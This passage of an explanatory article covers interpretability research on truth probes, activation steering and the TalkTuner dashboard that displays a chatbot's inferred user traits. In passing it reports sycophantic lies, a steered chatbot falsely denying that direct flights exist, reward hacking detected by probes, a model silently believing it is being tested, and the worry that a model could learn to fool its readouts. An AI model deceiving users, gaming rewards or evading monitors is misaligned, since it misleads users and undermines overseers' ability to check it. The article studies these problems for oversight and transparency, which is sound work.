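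These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a retest on the slightly newer LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. ITI raised truthfulness only from 56.4 to 57.6 percent and informativeness from 25.6 to 27.8 percent. Both the model and the judge were different, so the retest does not show why the gain shrank.

### Does the model know the truth?

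The 40-point gap compared two different tasks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Inside-Out* (2025). They paired correct answers with wrong ones and defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They computed external scores using only the probabilities the model assigns to words, including its probability of calling an answer true, and internal scores using a linear probe.

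They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The internal score was better for all three, by a relative 40 percent on average (equivalent to going from 50 to 70), ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. This is good evidence that a model's activations contain information about correctness that is missing from its answers.

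It is less clear that probes detect truth. Models usually learn to be honest and to follow instructions, so in most training data for probes, true answers also follow instructions and are likely. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated these properties in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, they told a model to put its answer in square brackets, then compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square brackets.

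They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always backward. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on this test, so they usually ranked the wrong answer that followed instructions above the true one. The exception scored 0.96 but got 0 on another test. A new probe, whose training data included cases where the model had been told to answer wrongly, scored 1.0. It was designed for this problem, but it also scored highest (0.98) at telling true from false answers when the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading correlations remain.

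Probes can also confuse truth with grammar. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it was nearly perfect on such sentences, but on sentences with "not" it nearly always labeled true ones false and false ones true. In the middle layers, it handled both. Counting was harder for the probes. One trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model did represent the answer, but along a different direction.

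In other cases the representation itself is fragile. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, rearranged their word order or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered versions. Even with the new probes, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became more unusual, both on TruthfulQA and on simpler facts.

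Other results are more favorable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalize well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negated statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposing that a network can contain both broad truth directions and narrow ones that work for a single kind of statement. Their probes transferred well among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a chatbot drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all of these kinds did well on each.

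A probe can often recover what a model has learned about plainly worded facts, but nobody has found a method of detecting truth that works for every sentence in every setting. The failure on sycophancy is an especially serious problem because flattering the user is one of the things people would most want a lie detector to catch.

### When steering works

A direction that detects truth well may not improve a model's answers. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along several directions and measured the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one. Narrow directions improved the odds by about 5 percent on average, while a broad direction that classified every kind of truth well worsened them by about 7 percent. The narrow directions mostly strengthened correct answers the model already favored and rarely changed a wrong answer to a correct one.

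According to *Steering When Necessary* (2025), ITI may also spoil correct answers because it intervenes with the same strength on every answer. A method that adjusts the strength for each answer and leaves alone those that seem correct scored far higher on TruthfulQA.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that later work has dampened early optimism about steering, because the effect varies with the concept, prompt, dataset and layer. This matters for TalkTuner, which steers a chatbot's representation of its user. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs that steering will succeed: the activations for the two opposite behaviors form clearly separate clusters, and individual examples point in the same direction. In the attention head where ITI's probe was most accurate, the activations for true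 and false answers overlapped heavily.

### Training on toxic text to make it easier to remove

If separation matters, developers might improve it during training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested this idea with toxic language instead of truth.

If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of the concepts' directions must overlap. The team calls a concept's largest overlap with any other its entanglement. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving activations one unit along its direction also moves them 0.8 units forward or backward along another concept's direction, so steering toxicity unintentionally changes that concept too. In a tiny artificial network, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap.

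The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent. As it grew, the unsteered models generally wrote more toxic text. With ITI, toxicity fell until the share reached 10 percent, then rose.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, 0 to 100 | Error in predicting ordinary text |
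|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Filtered text only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Filtered text only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weakly steering the 4chan model left less toxicity than strongly steering the clean one, and did much less harm to general ability. The benefit extended beyond ITI to a common form of training on human preferences, after which toxicity was 27.5 for the 4chan model and 38.9 for the clean one.

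The risk is that an unsteered copy of the 4chan model is worse than a clean model. The experiment also covered only one concept, in models with a billion parameters. Li and colleagues say practitioners would have to find the right share by experiment. It is not yet known whether adding falsehoods to the training data would make truthfulness easier to steer.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests use single questions, but people have long conversations with chatbots. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 and followed it through scripted chats. In one, the chatbot began making wild claims about chakras. Afterward, the direction still worked for general science questions but had reversed for questions about chakras, so false answers looked factual.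 Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 percent to zero. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role that the chat had set up, since a story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect.

Viégas and her colleagues had already studied the related problem of how long a system prompt keeps influencing a chatbot. A system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the conversation, that companies use to customize a chatbot. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt drawn from a set of 100. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's message with a test question and scored the reply with a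 short program. If the prompt was "Always reply in French," the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

In 200 eight-round conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model followed its instructions significantly less as the rounds went on. It even began to follow the other copy's instructions. GPT-3.5 also followed its instructions less over time.

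The team's explanation is attention decay. For each new token, an attention head divides its attention among all the earlier ones. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share going to the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. This shows that attention to the prompt declines along with how well the chatbot follows it, but not that one causes the other. Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

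Their remedy, split-softmax, gives the system prompt more attention without retraining the model. If π is the prompt's share of attention, the method replaces it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2, and the share for the rest of the conversation drops from 0.96 to 0.8. A smaller k has a stronger effect.

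Split-softmax kept the chatbot following its instructions at least as well as two alternatives that lowered its MMLU score by the same amount. One of these, repeating the system prompt during the conversation, worked better in later rounds but took up space in the chatbot's limited context. With all three methods, the chatbot did worse on MMLU as it followed the prompt more closely.

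## What does a chatbot infer about its user, and should the user see it?

In 2023 Viégas, whose first language is Portuguese, tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by asking what to wear to a formal work event. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT addressed her as a man and recommended a suit. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. Viégas told Wattenberg about the exchange, and they wondered whether the chatbot had an internal model of gender and what else it might be guessing (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*).

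The exchange alone doesn't show that the chatbot had a model of its user. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) concede that any language model that takes in enough of the conversation might switch to feminine forms, because the word "dress" makes them more likely. They guessed that the network has an internal "gender" feature, that the mention of a dress flipped it, and that the same thing happens in English, where it is harder to notice. When they published the essay, they had no specific evidence of such a feature in any large system.

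### The case for gauges

People use machines more safely when they can see what is going on inside, which is why cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. A chatbot offers only text, and its internal state may include things it "cannot or will not express." A 53-year-old in London who asks for fashion advice would want to know if the chatbot is writing for a teenager in Cleveland. If the question is medical or legal, a wrong guess about the user's age or country could do harm.

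In the essay, Viégas and Wattenberg assume that networks contain at least partial world models, and propose showing two of them. The User Model is the network's internal representation of the person using it, which may include judgments as well as facts such as age. The System Model is the network's representation of itself and its behavior. They avoided the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness, which they don't claim. Their example of both is a widely reported 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone "You have not been a good user" and added, "I have been a good Bing."

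Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports further examples from a talk Viégas gave that November. Researchers had asked a chatbot whether it preferred a smaller or a bigger government. It chose smaller after they introduced themselves as a conservative man, and bigger after they introduced themselves as a liberal woman. A display of the user's inferred politics would warn people that such an answer is not objective. Viégas also wanted "a little warning sign, just like my car dashboard" for when a chatbot switches from fact to fiction.

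In the same talk she compared chatbots to early steam locomotives, which had controls for moving and stopping but no gauge for water consumption. Some exploded and killed people. Railways later built dynamometer cars, carriages full of measuring instruments, and safety improved. The comparison shows why instruments are worth having but understates the difficulty of building them for chatbots, because researchers still have to find out which internal states matter and how to read them, whereas railway engineers already knew that water and coal mattered.

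Viégas and Wattenberg recommend a display of plain lights, dials and gauges. A cartoon face would imply far more than the instrument had measured, while something that looks like machinery reminds people that they are using a machine. Choosing what to show is harder. For this they borrow a test from a saying about speech: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?" A coding assistant might estimate a programmer's skill accurately, but some programmers would find the estimate reassuring and others insulting. Gender is relevant to advice about clothes, but inferring it automatically causes many problems.

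The readings can be useful even when they are unstable. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. If a chatbot's display wavered between "adult" and "child", the user would likewise know to clarify.

### How TalkTuner works

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a working prototype of the idea. Yida Chen led the project, and Viégas and Wattenberg advised it. TalkTuner runs on LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model, because the method requires access to the model's activations. A panel beside the chat shows the user's inferred age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users can "pin" a value and have the chatbot answer again.

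The team needed conversations with labeled users to train its probes but found no suitable collection, so it used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, such as an older adult or someone with a high school education. GPT-4 then predicted the users' attributes from the text. Its predictions matched the labels 88 percent of the time for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but were unreliable for education. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

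TalkTuner reads an attribute such as age by adding "I think the age of this user is" after the user's latest message and taking the 5,120 activations at the last token. A linear probe for each category computes a weighted sum s of these activations and converts it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a sum of 0 gives 50 percent and a sum of 2 gives 88 percent. These reading probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate on synthetic conversations held out from training.

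The added words prompt the model to infer the user's age, so a correct reading doesn't prove that the model represents age when it is simply answering a question. A second set of probes, the control probes, gives better evidence that it does. They use the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and were still 91 to 96 percent accurate.

TalkTuner also uses the control probes for steering, adding eight times a probe's direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29 while the chatbot writes. To test this, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each, steering toward opposite values such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the groups, a task where guessing would be right half the time. It succeeded for 93 to 100 percent of the questions when the steering used control probes and 80 to 93 percent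 when it used reading probes. As with ITI, the best directions for reading were not the best for steering.

When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights. Recommending a cheaper connection would have been ordinary tailoring, but the chatbot denied that the other option existed. Other changes were milder. For a user with little schooling, the chatbot called DNA "a special book," and it suggested more expensive cars and apartments as the team steered harder toward high status. The team produced these changes by deliberately pushing the activations, so they don't show how often the chatbot would treat a poorer person this way in an ordinary conversation.

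### Why not just ask the chatbot?

A simpler dashboard would ask the chatbot what it infers about the user and display the reply. Chen and colleagues used the same synthetic conversations to compare several ways of getting this information.

| Percent correct | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in a user message | 48 | 10 | 60 | 41 |
| Asking in a system message | 49 | 69 | 60 | 58 |
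| Making the chatbot complete "I think the … of this user is" | 60 | 86 | 45 | 77 |
| Reading probe | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |

Much of the failure came from refusals: when asked about the user's gender, the chatbot declined to guess in 88 percent of conversations. In one case the intermediate layers pointed to the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a noncommittal answer. The probes also had an advantage in the comparison because they learned from thousands of labeled conversations, while the chatbot had no such examples. Even so, a user who asked this chatbot would usually not have found out what its activations contained.

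LLaMA2-Chat is an old model, and newer ones may be better at describing themselves. Anthropic has found evidence that its Claude models can report on their own internal states to a limited extent. But a newer model's text can still leave out something important. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes showed that the model believed it was being tested when its text did not mention this. Such a belief is part of what Viégas calls the System Model.

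The descriptions also mentioned traits the model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. This is evidence that newer chatbots represent their users too, although it doesn't show that they treat users differently as a result. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its case studies with other methods.

### What 19 people made of it

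Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each used an ordinary chat window, a dashboard that only displayed the user model, and one with controls. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what people reported about themselves 78 percent of the time on average. The team did not ask about socioeconomic status. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women, but with 11 women and 8 men in the study, the gap may be due to chance. One woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, and the dashboard then showed a man with little schooling.

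A wrong reading can mean that the probe misread the model or that the model was wrong about the user. In the second case, the dashboard is accurately showing the model's mistake. One man's dashboard showed "female," and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which a reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behavior. They also tested the probes on five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The reading probe averaged 85 percent accuracy across men and women, lower than on synthetic conversations but well above chance.

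Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00), and they were significantly more willing to use the chatbot again with the dashboard than without it. Five said they were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, in some cases because of targeted advertising. But discomfort didn't necessarily make people want the display gone. One said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able ..."

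Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by changing a setting to see what another kind of user would get. Three got more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as men than when it treated them as women. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile." Finding bias often lowered participants' trust in the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to how accurately it modeled them, which is risky because a chatbot that correctly infers someone's age may still be wrong about flights to Hawaii.

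The study covered one model and used probes trained on synthetic conversations. Its 19 participants were unusually well educated. Ten had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 16 were students or researchers. The study relied on ratings and interviews, so it can't show whether the dashboard led anyone to a better decision.

### Objections and replies

A dashboard might help people misuse a chatbot. Someone trying to make it produce harmful text could watch the readings and see which messages were working. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that a speedometer also tempts drivers to find out how fast the car will go, and is still worth having. This is only an analogy, and they say the problem needs more investigation.

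The model might also learn to fool the readout, or trick users into telling it what the display shows. The essay argues that a readout gives people information about the model that the model may not be able to use. That advantage could disappear if developers trained a model to produce good readings. To keep users from being tricked, the essay suggests a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions, which seems weak protection for a product with so many users.

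Participants in a 2025 workshop on interpretability at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also said that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, according to Weaver. Users should see a stereotype if it is in the chatbot, but the display is misleading if the stereotype comes from the probe's training data. TalkTuner's data came from models instructed to make each user's gender show. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 look for unintended associations, such as luxury cars with men, and it found them in at most 1.3 percent of conversations. But that check wouldn't catch a stereotype in how the models portrayed gender itself. Using real conversations, as the workshop proposed, would be a better remedy.

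The other problem was that a simple display can hide how complicated the system is. Chen and colleagues compare TalkTuner to early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. The analogy is imperfect, because a chatbot's user has no equivalent of the tank to check. The steering results are a stronger reply, since they show that these four attributes affect the answers, though not that they are the four most worth displaying.

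Finally, people may use the controls to choose a bias they like. The man who kept getting dresses would have welcomed stereotypically male suggestions. Chen and colleagues conclude that understanding and control may serve users like him better than automatically removing all bias. They acknowledge that what an individual wants may conflict with what is good for society, and leave that question open. The conflict matters little for party clothes, but a similar control for political views could let people make a chatbot agree with them, which is the behavior Viégas wanted a dashboard to expose.

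### Control, standards and disclosure

The 2023 essay was mainly about showing internal states. In *Dashboards for AI*, an article for the US National Academy of Engineering's magazine *The Bridge*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give more attention to controlling them. They point out that the artificial horizon and the altimeter made aircraft both safer and easier to control, and suggest that adjustable dashboards may be especially important for protecting children. They don't explain how this would work. It would presumably depend on recognizing that a user is a child, and TalkTuner's evidence on that is weak because all its participants were adults and its "child" category came from conversations that language models had written.

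In the article, Viégas and Wattenberg also connect dashboards to public rules. They argue that speed limits work because cars have speedometers, and that it is hard to agree on limits for something people can't see. If some readings prove useful across many chatbots, those readings could become standards, and society could then decide what limits to set. Viégas and Wattenberg don't propose any particular limit.

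Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has gone further and called for chatbot companies to disclose these inferences. He tried the dashboard for a 2025 article in *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*. When he asked for a baby shower gift, the dashboard classified him as a young, middle-class woman. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the classification changed to upper-class, and the chatbot suggested Gucci Baby and Cartier. Zittrain also imagines a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a customer is ready to spend. He writes that "we could ask or demand" that operators share what their models "believe" about users and let users correct mistakes. This may be necessary for closed models, because outsiders can't read their activations as Chen's team read LLaMA's.

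Showing users what a chatbot infers about them leaves open who else may use that information. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all of them appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely. Chen and colleagues argue that TalkTuner's controls are more private than typing personal details into a conversation, because they change only the model's activations, not the chat history. But a company running such a dashboard could still record the settings, so the privacy benefit depends on its policy.

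### Readouts inside AI companies

AI companies have started using internal readouts themselves, mostly to catch misbehavior. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic wants them because a monitor that reads only a model's text may miss more problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now runs product monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, though its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Another company, Goodfire, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that its probes detect when a model is cheating to earn its training reward.

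This work supports Viégas's premise that text is not enough, but it serves different people. In the abstract of her 2024 talk *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas says that interpretability can make networks safer and more effective only if lay users have access to it as well as experts. A company's monitor looks for behavior that the company wants to prevent, and would not necessarily tell a customer that the chatbot had taken her for a man. Some newer tools are public, including an online demonstration of a method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), who describe the method in *Circuits Updates*, address their post to researchers.

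There is a reasonable case for letting experts see a chatbot's inferences about its user first, because they can investigate a doubtful reading, while an ordinary user may simply believe it. But TalkTuner's participants found something that its developers had not thought to look for. When one of them asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives and then set his socioeconomic status toward "low," the chatbot cut the trip to eight days.
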